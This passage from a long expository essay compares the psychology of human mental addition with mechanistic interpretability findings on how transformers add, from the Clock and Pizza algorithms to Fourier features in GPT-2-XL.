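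A model could also pass the test by averaging, without adding the way any particular person does. A model trained on text from millions of people might be closer to each person than those people are to one another, just as an average guess is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses.

Researchers also have to choose which people to compare the model with. Including children who count on their fingers would widen the range of human methods and make it easier for a model to fall within it. For a single forward pass, the fairest comparison is probably with adults who learned arithmetic at school and are working without paper.

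Suppose some of these adults use columns and the rest use compensation, while a model uses table and estimate. If the measure records only whether a method finds the last digit separately, the model matches the adults who use columns, so its difference from people is not fundamental. If the measure records only whether a method relies on an estimate, the model differs from all the adults, so the difference is fundamental unless enough adults turn out to estimate as well.

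## How people add

Hardly anyone has memorised the answer to 36+59, so adults who work it out in their heads must take several steps. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults also work out 3+2 in steps or just remember the answer. They have studied such small sums closely because people use them to work out larger ones.

### Why larger sums take longer

People take longer to add larger numbers, even when both numbers have a single digit. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect. In 1972, Groen and Parkman gave first graders sums no larger than 5+4 and had them press a button labelled with the answer. As Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, recount, the children's response times depended mainly on the smaller operand and grew by about 410 milliseconds (ms) per unit:

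$$RT = a + 410 \times \min(m, n)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the operands, and $a$ is the time for everything else, such as reading the problem and finding the button. We would expect this pattern if children start from the larger number and count on. For 2+4, a child would start at 4 and count 5, 6. By the formula, 4+3 should take 820 ms longer than 4+1. Doubles such as 3+3 were an exception. Children answered them quickly whatever their size, so Groen and Parkman inferred that the children remembered the answers.

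For adults, the slope was only 20 ms per unit. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that silent counting takes about 125 ms per number, which is too slow for adults to have been counting in the ordinary sense on every sum. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults normally remember the answer and count only in the roughly 5 percent of cases where memory fails. If they then count at a first grader's 410 ms per unit, the average slope is 0.05 × 410, or about 20 ms.

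An average can also hide the mix of methods children use. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler asked children how they had solved each sum. They reported counting on from the larger number only about a third of the time, although their average response times fitted that method well.

Adults mix methods too. In 1996, LeFevre and colleagues asked 16 adults how they had solved single-digit sums. The adults reported retrieval (remembering the answer) for more than 80 percent of sums with totals up to 10, but for only 47 percent of larger sums, leaving out doubles. Much of the problem-size effect therefore comes from people switching to slower methods when the numbers get bigger. But response times also rose somewhat with size on the sums people said they had remembered. Either larger sums are harder to remember, or people sometimes think they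 are remembering when they are doing something else.

### Remembering or counting very fast

Barrouillet and Thevenot suspect the latter. They timed 91 students on the 16 sums with operands from 1 to 4, giving each sum six times. For sums other than doubles, response times rose by about 20 ms for every unit in the total, from 673 ms for 2+1 to 752 ms for 3+4. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that such easy sums differ enough in familiarity to explain this rise. Even in reading, where familiarity varies enormously, people take only about 15 ms longer to recognise a word that occurs 60 times per million than one that occurs 3,000 times per million.

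Their alternative is that adults still count, but too fast to notice. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) describes how this might work. To add 3+2, a person would move three places along the number sequence, then two more, and arrive at the answer. The process would apply only to operands up to 4, because people can attend to about four items at once. To test this, the researchers gave 90 adults all 81 sums with operands from 1 to 9. Among small sums that participants said they had answered from memory, response times grew steadily with the size of the operands, but only when both operands were 4 or less.

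*“Compacted” procedures for adults' simple addition* (Chen and Campbell, 2017) defends retrieval using the same data. Among the 51 adults who reported remembering nearly all the small sums, 4+1 took 795 ms on average and 3+2 took 843 ms. The two should take equally long if adults move one place at a time through both operands, since each sum requires five moves. Chen and Campbell also doubt that anything changes at 4. When they excluded sums with a 1, response times rose in an almost straight line from totals of 5 to totals of 8, and sums such as 6+2 lay on the same line as 3+2. Only totals of 9 and 10 broke the pattern, and people know the pairs that make 10 unusually well.

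Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply that Chen and Campbell removed the boundary by leaving out inconvenient sums. They see no reason to treat 10 as special, because people in this experiment were no faster on totals of 10 than on totals of 9. Without totals of 10, the slope for sums with an operand above 4 was still only 1 ms per unit. People also got slower at adding 1 up to 4+1 and then faster at 5+1, as Thevenot and Barrouillet would expect if the method changes there.

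Chen and Campbell still need to explain why anyone would remember 2+1 faster than 3+4. They use a model of memory that Campbell published in 1995, the network interference model. In this model, a sum activates its own stored answer along with those of similar sums, so 3+4 also activates 3+5. The stored facts then suppress one another over repeated cycles until one is active enough to become the answer. The competition depends partly on how similar the totals are. For a larger total $L$ and a smaller total $S$, the model measures similarity as

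$$\log\frac{L}{L-S}$$

With logarithms to base 10, this gives 0.60 for 4 and 3 but 0.95 for 9 and 8. Larger totals therefore face stronger competition from their neighbours and take more cycles to retrieve. For the 12 sums in dispute, the number of cycles correlated at 0.96 with people's response times. But the model did not reproduce how quickly people add 1. Thevenot and Barrouillet also object that it predicts a size effect for sums with larger operands, where they found none.

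Experiments on practice are a bigger problem for the counting theory. If people get faster at a procedure, they should also get faster at unpractised problems they solve the same way. In experiments that Chen and Campbell review, adults who practised 0+3 became faster at 0+8, as if they had got quicker at applying a rule, but practising sums such as 4+3 did not help with others such as 3+2. Practice at counting can carry over to new problems, since adults who practised counting along the alphabet (B+5=G) improved on new letters. Thevenot and Barrouillet's short rejoinder doesn't address these results. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, argues more generally that the evidence for recall is not clear-cut.

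Response times show only when a calculation ends. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) tried to follow the calculation as it happened. Thirty adults moved a finger up a tablet screen towards a number line from 0 to 10. A sum appeared once the finger was moving, and they had to point to the answer. For both 6+3 and 3+6, the finger first headed towards 6 and then veered towards 9. It took about 50 to 60 ms longer to reach its final course for each unit increase in the smaller operand.

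This looks like counting on from the larger number, whereas Uittenhove and colleagues propose a process that works through both operands. Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues grant that people could instead be searching a memorised table, from 6+1 to 6+2 to 6+3, which would look the same. A number line on the screen might encourage people to think of adding as movement, although the overall times were similar to those in ordinary experiments. The finger experiment also mixed additions with subtractions, which may have affected the results. Campbell, Chen and Azhar (2021), in *Not toeing the number line for simple arithmetic*, tested an earlier finding that people add faster when the second number appears on the right, as if their attention were moving that way. They found a significant advantage for the right only when the two operations were mixed.

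Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues looked for signs of counting in the brain by scanning 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults, while they did sums with totals up to 10. If people switch from counting to remembering as they grow up, larger sums should raise activity in different brain regions in adults than in children. In the eight- and nine-year-olds, many of whom still count, activity rose with the total in three regions. The same regions responded to the total in older participants, but only when both numbers being added were 4 or less. In two areas, one associated with number and the other with learning procedures, the response to these small sums grew with age. The researchers conclude that counting became automatic rather than being replaced by memory.

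The response times from this study don't show the same boundary. With totals of 10 excluded, adults answering aloud slowed by 59 ms per unit when both operands were 4 or less and by 67 ms when one was larger. That may be partly because the researchers kept sums that include a 1, which people answer quickly and which are more common among the smaller totals in the second group. The scans can also be read in other ways, because activity in a region doesn't show which process produced it. The researchers suggest that people may solve the larger sums in more varied ways, which would make any pattern harder to detect.

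Recent studies of children have not settled the question. Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, tested 61 first and sixth graders on single-digit sums. By sixth grade, the size effect had disappeared for doubles but remained for all other sums, and they found no sign of a separate process for very small sums. They take this as support for retrieval. However, Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, found signs that counting becomes automatic only at around 13, so sixth graders may be slightly too young to show it.

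The practice experiments suggest that most adults retrieve sums from memory rather than count quickly, but this matters less for the comparison with transformers than it might seem. In Campbell's model, many stored facts become active together, and the one with the most support becomes the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models in a similar way, and consider them alien partly for this reason. Fast counting would proceed one step at a time, but people would be no more aware of it than of retrieval.

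### How people choose a method

People clearly use several methods for larger sums. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) lists three ways to solve 5+7. We can remember the answer, count up seven from 5, or split the problem into easier ones, such as 5+5=10 and 10+2=12. Psychologists call the last method decomposition. For 8+9, Cragg and colleagues expect adults to favour 8+10−1, while children may use the more demanding 8+2+7.

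Their experiment tested how much each method relies on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. They told 83 children and 39 adults which method to use. While adding, the participants also watched for a pattern in a sequence, which required them to keep updating the last few items in memory. The researchers compared this with an easier task, watching for a single item, to make sure that any slowdown didn't come only from doing two things at once. Both children and adults used working memory with every method, including remembering the answer.

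In 1984, Siegler and Shrager proposed a model of how people choose between methods, which Uittenhove and colleagues describe in detail. Each sum has links of different strengths to several possible answers, including wrong ones. A person tries to remember an answer, and the chance that answer $i$ comes to mind depends on its share of the total strength:

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If the link to that answer is strong enough to pass a confidence threshold, the person gives the answer. Otherwise they try again, and after a certain number of failures they turn to another method, such as counting.

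Suppose 5 has 80 percent of the strength for 4+1, 9 has 30 percent for 4+5, and no other answer to either sum is strong enough to pass the threshold. Someone who allows themselves three attempts will remember the answer to 4+1 with probability $1-0.2^3$, or about 99 percent. They will remember the answer to 4+5 with probability $1-0.7^3$, or about 66 percent, so they will have to work it out about a third of the time.

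Every time a child answers a sum, the link between that sum and that answer becomes stronger, whether the answer is right or wrong and whatever method produced it. Small sums come up often and are easy to count correctly, so their correct answers soon have the strongest links. Larger sums become linked to more wrong answers. In simulations, the model gradually shifts from counting to retrieval, starting with the smallest sums.

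In Siegler and Shrager's model, people try memory first and count only if it fails to give a convincing answer, so they don't need to decide consciously which method suits a sum. This weakens the contrast that Beckmann and Queloz draw between language models, whose mechanisms have no central control, and people, who can set a shortcut aside. People can certainly decide to use a particular method, as Cragg and colleagues' participants did when told to, but in everyday arithmetic the choice may often be automatic. Siegler and Shrager's model still differs from a transformer in that its methods come one after the other rather than in parallel.

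### Checks and estimates

People can also tell that an answer is wrong without working out the right one. The psychologist Patrick Lemaire and his colleagues showed people completed multiplications and asked whether they were true. A product is odd only if both operands are odd, and people reject errors that break this rule, such as 4×8=33, faster than errors that don't, such as 4×8=34. They are also quicker to reject a supposed multiple of 5 that doesn't end in 0 or 5.

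These effects vary with how useful the rules are. In *What Affects Strategy Selection in Arithmetic?* (1999), Lemaire and Reder found that the parity effect was larger when more of the false answers had the wrong parity. The effect also grew during the experiment, as if people were learning to rely on parity. Their use of parity resembles the parity checks that Beckmann and Queloz describe in language models.

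But people may not be applying a rule about parity. Three quarters of products are even, so an odd answer to a multiplication may simply look unfamiliar. Lochy and colleagues tested this in *The Odd-Even Effect in Multiplication* (2000) with problems in which both operands were odd. People were slow to reject an even answer to 7×9, although the parity rule should have let them reject it quickly. This suggests that familiarity with even products explains the effect better. For addition, such familiarity cannot help, because only half of all sums are even. People in these experiments also judged an answer they were given, whereas someone who has to produce the answer to 36+59 may never think about whether it is odd.

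There is stronger evidence that people have separate ways of finding exact and approximate answers. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues trained Russian-English bilinguals on a set of sums in one language, then tested them in both. They were slower to choose the exact total in the language they had not trained in, but the language made no difference when they chose the closest estimate. Exact sums, unlike estimates, seem to rely on memory for words.

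Brain scans show a similar division. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* (Prado, Lu and colleagues, 2013) summarises several studies, including one by Dehaene and colleagues. Exact arithmetic tends to involve areas on the left side of the brain that support verbal memory for facts, and approximate arithmetic a network further up, in the frontal and parietal lobes, that also handles quantities.

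Brain damage can affect exact calculation and estimation to very different degrees. Dehaene and Cohen described a patient in 1991 who could not decide whether 2+2 was 3 or 4 but consistently preferred 3 to 9. In *Approximate Quantities and Exact Number Words* (2003), Lemer and colleagues compared two other patients. One had damage to the parietal lobe, was poor at estimating and had more trouble with subtraction than with multiplication. The other had lost much of their language and had more trouble with multiplication, presumably because people learn multiplication tables by heart.

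The split between an estimate and an exact last digit in Claude's circuit for 36+59 therefore partly resembles how people handle numbers. But Claude needs both parts to reach 95, whereas someone who adds in columns or counts up from one of the numbers can get there without estimating. The patients show that people can estimate when they cannot calculate exactly, but not that healthy adults estimate every time they add, or that they combine the estimate with a last digit to get the answer.

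### How much people differ

Even students at the same university differ in how they respond to very small sums. Of the 91 in Barrouillet and Thevenot's study, 15 were no slower when either operand was larger. They were the fastest, averaging 629 ms, and probably remembered the answers. Another 44 slowed down as either operand grew and averaged 761 ms. The rest were affected by the size of only one operand. People with better working memory tended to be faster and less affected by size. Each extra unit in the total added 8 ms in a group with high working memory scores and 26 ms in a group with low scores.

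Schooling makes a difference as well. In a 2001 study by Campbell and Xue, adults educated in China reported remembering nearly all single-digit products, while North Americans said they worked some of them out. Prado and colleagues scanned 27 Chinese and 26 American adults as they judged whether products were correct. Both groups were slower on large problems such as 6×7 than on small ones such as 3×4, but apparently for different reasons. Large problems increased activity more in the Chinese group in areas that process the sounds of words, which fits with reciting a memorised table, and more in the American group in an area associated with calculation.

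Chen and Campbell describe a similar contrast in addition. Practising 2×3 made Canadian adults slower at 2+3, but it did not slow Chinese adults. Strengthening the Canadians' memory of one fact may have suppressed their memory of the other. Chinese adults might therefore add small numbers by a fast procedure rather than recall the sums. But they may also keep multiplication more separate from addition because of how they learned it, since Chinese children often learn each product in only one order, with the smaller number first.

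Children in parts of Asia learn to add on an abacus, a frame on which beads in columns stand for digits, and with enough practice they can calculate by picturing one. Frank and Barner studied such children in India in *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012). Their results suggest that the children hold the abacus in visual memory column by column. Speech interfered relatively little with their calculations compared with those of untrained people. For these children, exact arithmetic doesn't seem to depend on words the way it did for Dehaene's bilinguals. Their columns still follow base ten, but they store digits as positions of beads.

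Calendar calculators are rarer. They can name the day of the week for almost any date, and many are autistic. The task is a form of modular addition with a modulus of 7. An ordinary year has 52 weeks and one day, so if a date falls on a Monday this year, it falls on a Tuesday next year unless a leap day comes in between. In *Do Calendrical Savants Use Calculation to Answer Date Questions?* (2009), Cowan and Frith note that many of these people take longer over more distant years, which could mean that they calculate or that they have practised nearby years more. In the only two people they managed to scan, date questions and ordinary mental arithmetic both increased activity in the parietal lobe, and more distant dates increased it further. Cowan and Frith conclude that the skill comes from intensive practice at calculation, using the same abilities as ordinary mental arithmetic.

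## How small transformers learn clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on one kind of modular addition and then worked out its method. The model turned numbers into angles and added the angles using trigonometry. Much of the talk about transformers computing in alien ways starts from this result. Calendar calculators, people who can work out the weekday of a given date, get good at another kind of modular addition through years of practice.

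The transformer had a single layer. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own token, and nothing about the token for 56 marked it as one more than 55.

### Numbers as angles

The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 10. The numbers 0 to 9 are spaced 36° apart around a circle, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The two angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. This is the right answer, since 6 + 8 is 14, which wraps round to 4. The wrapping needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

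The network stores each position on the circle as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine. For a modulus $P$, the coordinates of the number $a$ are

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the point goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $P$. In the example, $k$ is 1. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in the network's activity that holds such a cosine and sine, and its period is $P/k$.

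To add $a$ and $b$, the network combines their coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_k a \cos w_k b - \sin w_k a \sin w_k b$$

$$\sin w_k(a+b) = \sin w_k a \cos w_k b + \cos w_k a \sin w_k b$$

For 6 and 8, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.31 and the sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The angle-addition identities combine these into −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°.

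The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b) \cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b) \sin w_k c$$

The right answer, 4, scores 1, the highest possible value. But 3 and 5 are only 36° away, so each scores cos 36°, or about 0.81. A little noise could make one of them score higher than 4.

A second frequency widens the gap. At frequency 3, consecutive numbers are 108° apart, so 3 and 5 now score −0.31. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 3 and 5 a total of 0.50 each, compared with 2 for the right answer. The numbers 1 and 7 are close to 4 at frequency 3 but were far from it at frequency 1, so they also total 0.50 each. All other numbers total less than zero.

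With 113 numbers, a single frequency is even less useful. Whichever frequency is used, some wrong answer is only about 3° from the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 14, the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer get this score, but frequency 35 gives them −0.99. Both frequencies give high scores to the numbers 16 away from the right answer, but frequency 52 gives those numbers negative scores. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

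### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication, but later papers usually call it the Clock. Their first evidence is a set of repeating patterns in the network. The weights that turn tokens into vectors could mix up to 56 frequencies, but only six appear with any strength, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The attention heads and neurons show similar patterns. For instance, one neuron's activity rises and falls with frequency 42 as either operand changes. These patterns make the Clock plausible, but a network could contain them and still calculate in some other way.

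The output from the neurons depends almost entirely on ten directions in their activity, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The formula for the cosine or sine of the total accounts for 93 to 98 percent of the variation along each direction. The score formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output.

The researchers also looked at single neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula using products of sines and cosines at just one frequency explains most of what the neuron does. Two of the four attention heads appear to do part of the multiplication, while the other two only strengthen the signals.

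The fourth line of evidence, ablation, is the strongest because it is causal. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse. Removing all activity along the ten directions made it perform worse than if it had assigned equal probability to all 113 answers. But removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to lower, by 70 percent. If the network had also relied on some other method, this should have raised the loss.

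Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned the same procedure with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies varied from network to network.

None of the networks started out this way. In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the main network memorised the sums it saw and failed on the others. Over the next 8,000 passes, the circuit formed alongside the memorised answers, but accuracy on new sums did not visibly improve. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It depends on a penalty for large weights, which favours the circuit because it needs less total weight than memorising almost 4,000 sums.

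Children in Siegler and Shrager's model go in the opposite direction, from working sums out to remembering them. Remembering saves a child time, but the network's forward pass takes equally long whether it remembers or calculates, and the penalty works against storing answers.

### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply one operand's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because one number can determine how strongly a head copies a token while the other determines what it copies. To see what happens without this option, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), trained an ordinary one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, along with a second one whose fixed attention could only add the two operands' vectors. Both networks learned to answer every sum correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary one seemed to use the Clock.

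The other network used a procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two operands, which usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. With a modulus of 10, 6 and 8 sum to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. The midpoint of 5 and 9, which also sum to 4, lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the opposite side, at 72°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer has a different line.

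To get from the line to the answer, the network in effect doubles the angle. Twice 72° is 144°, and twice 252° is 144° plus a full turn, so both directions lead to 4. It can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

Neurons that set negative values to zero can easily produce absolute values, whereas they are less suited to multiplication.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, although the answers are 7 and 9. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The formula for the Pizza's scores shows the problem:

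$$\left|\cos \frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The Pizza network's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the operands are nearly opposite on the circle. Each frequency has different weak pairs, so using several circles can compensate for the weak pairs of each one. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 33 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91 percent, while the Clock network needed only three to get every sum right.

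The extra factor also helps distinguish the two procedures. The score of the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the operands in the Pizza network, and much less in the Clock network. For single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

Zhong and colleagues could make newly trained networks switch from the Pizza to the Clock by gradually strengthening attention. Many networks learned neither. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, by the researchers' strict criterion. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which nobody has analysed in the same detail.

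### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The two remainders are enough to identify it because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1.

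We can add 6 and 8 modulo 10 by using remainders. Both numbers are even, so their sum is even. They leave remainders of 1 and 3 when divided by 5, so their sum leaves a remainder of 4. The only even number from 0 to 9 with that remainder is 4, so the answer is 4. A network could do the same with circles, because the numbers fall on two points at frequency 5, one for even and one for odd, and on five points at frequency 2, one for each remainder after division by 5.

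Because 59 and 113 are prime and can't be split into smaller factors, the paper replaces exact remainders with approximate groups, which are sets of numbers close together on the circle for a given frequency. With a modulus of 10, the nearest neighbours of 4 are 3 and 5 at frequency 1 but 1 and 7 at frequency 3. Only 4 is at the centre of both groups. Each neuron responds to groups like these, and adding up the responses picks out the number that fits at every frequency.

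This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, so that the highest possible score is $m$. For a modulus of $n$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a modulus of 113, a network needs four frequencies to have an even chance ($\rho = 0.5$) of a lead of more than a tenth of the highest score ($\delta = 0.1$). For a modulus a hundred times larger, it needs only eight. Nanda and colleagues found three to five frequencies, which fits this well, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks that learned addition with a modulus of 66, which has several factors, also tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders.

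Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They examined the signals entering the neurons in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the pairs of operands were spread over a disc, as we would expect if attention simply adds the operands' coordinates. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would have landed on the same point of a circle.

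This affects how the network gets the angle of the total, but not whether it does. The ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found are in the neurons' output, one step later. The two published networks still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the operands.

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm depends on the grain of the description. They use different operations and do worse on different pairs, but both narrow down the answer with several overlapping groups. A description loose enough to cover both networks also covers the method of remainders for 27+48, which a person could use.

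### Why training finds circles

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain where the circles come from. They studied a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention, using a modulus of 23. Before training, a neuron's weights are random. Any list of 23 numbers, one for each possible operand, is the sum of a constant and waves with 11 different frequencies.

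If the starting weights are small, training strengthens each of these waves separately. A wave grows faster if it is already strong and if its position in the neuron's incoming weights matches its position in the outgoing ones. Small advantages compound, and He and colleagues prove that this kind of process leaves one dominant frequency in the neuron. The random starting weights determine which one.

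One neuron is a poor adder. Its contribution contains the Clock's score, along with unwanted terms that depend on where its wave starts. In a large network, these starting points are spread evenly, and the unwanted terms mostly cancel when the network adds up the contributions of all its neurons. Under ideal conditions, the score of an answer $c$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}[c = 2b]$$

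Here $p$ is the modulus, and each square bracket equals 1 if the equation in it holds after wrapping round and 0 otherwise. For 20+5 with a modulus of 23, the right answer, 2, gets 10.5. The answers 17 and 10, which are double 20 and double 5 after wrapping round, get 4.75 each. Every other answer gets −1.

The proofs assume neurons that square their input, which real networks rarely use. To test whether this matters, He and colleagues trained a network with ordinary neurons and then replaced the function those neurons apply to their input. With squares or absolute values, the network still got every sum right. With a function that left the input unchanged, accuracy fell to 4 percent, about the same as guessing.

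The theory does not yet fully describe a transformer. It leaves out attention, and its network uses all 11 available frequencies, while transformers use only a handful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that letting a network learn its own vectors for numbers, as transformers do, is enough to reduce how many frequencies it uses, but the reason is unknown.

### Clock faces and cosines

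The Clock uses the same mathematics as a person who adds three hours by picturing the hour hand moving a quarter turn. Both add angles on a circle. The network's clocks are harder to picture. At frequency 14, the hand goes round 14 times as the number goes from 0 to 113, and numbers next to each other on the dial differ by 8. The network uses five such dials at once.

Pupils don't add with cosines, as a network that uses the Clock does. To add 6 and 8 modulo 10, most people would get 14 and then subtract 10. The network never produces 14 as a separate intermediate result, because 14 and 4 are the same point on its circles. This difference in intermediate states counts against strong equivalence.

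Errors are less informative, since the trained networks make almost none. The formula from He and colleagues suggests that a weaker network would tend to answer with double one of the operands, whereas a person who miscounts is more likely to be off by one. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction against people's mistakes.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) further develops the claim that models are disorderly, but the small transformer gives that claim less support. Although the transformer's frequencies work in parallel, they all carry out the same procedure. Once the memorised answers have faded, the network has few shortcuts left that could override that procedure.

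It is also unclear how much of the method's strangeness comes from the transformer and how much from its training. Children learn to count and compare amounts long before they see a table of sums. This network saw only sums modulo 113, and its tokens carried no information about order or size. If we multiply every number in the table by 14, modulo 113, all the sums remain correct, so the training data make the order 0, 1, 2 no more natural than 0, 14, 28. A person who had to learn 113 unfamiliar symbols from such a table could work out which symbol meant 0, but not which meant 1.

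Circles also suit modular addition unusually well, because its numbers wrap round. In ordinary addition they don't, so size matters too. Language models learn from text that uses numbers to count people, measure distances and put things in order, so representing size is useful to them in a way it wasn't for the small transformer. If they also use circles to add 36 and 59, the modular training task alone can't explain why transformers use circles.

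## How numbers are represented in models and in people

Language models represent numbers on circles for ordinary addition too. Those who think models do arithmetic in a fundamentally different way from people often cite this as evidence, because psychologists usually describe people as placing numbers along a line. Others reply that models also represent numbers along a line, and that people don't rely on the line alone.

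### Waves in ordinary addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model, extra training on adding two numbers up to 260, with prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model got 99.7 percent of new sums right. It has a single token for every number up to 520, so it had to produce the whole total in one forward pass.

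The researchers converted the residual stream into output scores after every layer to see how the answer developed. The network itself does this only after the last of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was seldom the right answer but often within 10 of it. If the model were retrieving a stored total, we would expect the right answer to appear more suddenly.

The researchers converted what each layer adds to the residual stream into scores for numbers. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP at layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while attention at layer 40 mainly produced score patterns that repeat every 5 and every 10 numbers. Most MLP layers also raised the scores of numbers close to 108.

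Any such pattern of scores is a sum of waves with different periods. Across all the test sums, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 repeats with the last digit. Periods of 5 and 2.5 both give patterns that repeat every five whole numbers. Longer waves favour a broad range of totals. The longest has only one peak between 0 and 520, but that peak is very flat. At a distance of $d$ from it, the wave's height is

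$$\cos\frac{2\pi d}{520}$$

which is still 0.993 ten numbers away. This wave barely separates 108 from 98 and 118, and the wave with a period of 10 doesn't separate them at all. The short waves are much better at ruling out close neighbours such as 107 and 109. For this sum, the five strongest waves together were enough to give 108 the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered waves out of the layers' output to see whether the model relies on them. They counted a wave as long if its period was more than about 10. Without any filtering, the model got 99.7 percent of sums right. With filtering, it got the following percentages:

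| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 99 | 6 |
| Short | 98 | 78 | 27 |

MLP layers supply most of the information about the total's rough size, and attention layers supply most of the information about its remainders. The division is not strict, since removing short waves from both types of layer does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The model's errors fit this pattern. Without long waves in its MLP layers, it missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

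In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues found that attention carries the operands to the last token and MLP layers produce the total there. This is compatible with the finding in GPT-2-XL if attention in that model copies remainders that earlier layers computed at other tokens, but the filtering experiment doesn't show where the remainders come from.

Before the model trained on any sums, its short waves were already present in the vectors that training on ordinary text had attached to the number tokens. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from a random start, it developed no short waves, reached only 94.4 percent accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54 percent from a random start. It reached 100 percent in all five attempts when the number vectors came from the text-trained model and were held fixed, while everything else started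 random.

Other models made errors that suggest the same method. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples and then a new sum, 93 percent of its errors were multiples of 10. The figure was 73 percent for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87 percent for Google's PaLM-2 and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers could not look inside PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the errors are the only evidence for those models. People also make such errors, by forgetting a carry or estimating badly. Zhou and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not whether the totals were too high or too low, so their figures don't distinguish a forgotten carry from a bad estimate.

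### A circle for each digit

A wave with a period of 10 gives the last digit but no other. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for the rest in Llama 3 8B, which has one token for each number up to 999, and Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into digits. They trained probes to place each digit $t$ of a number at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

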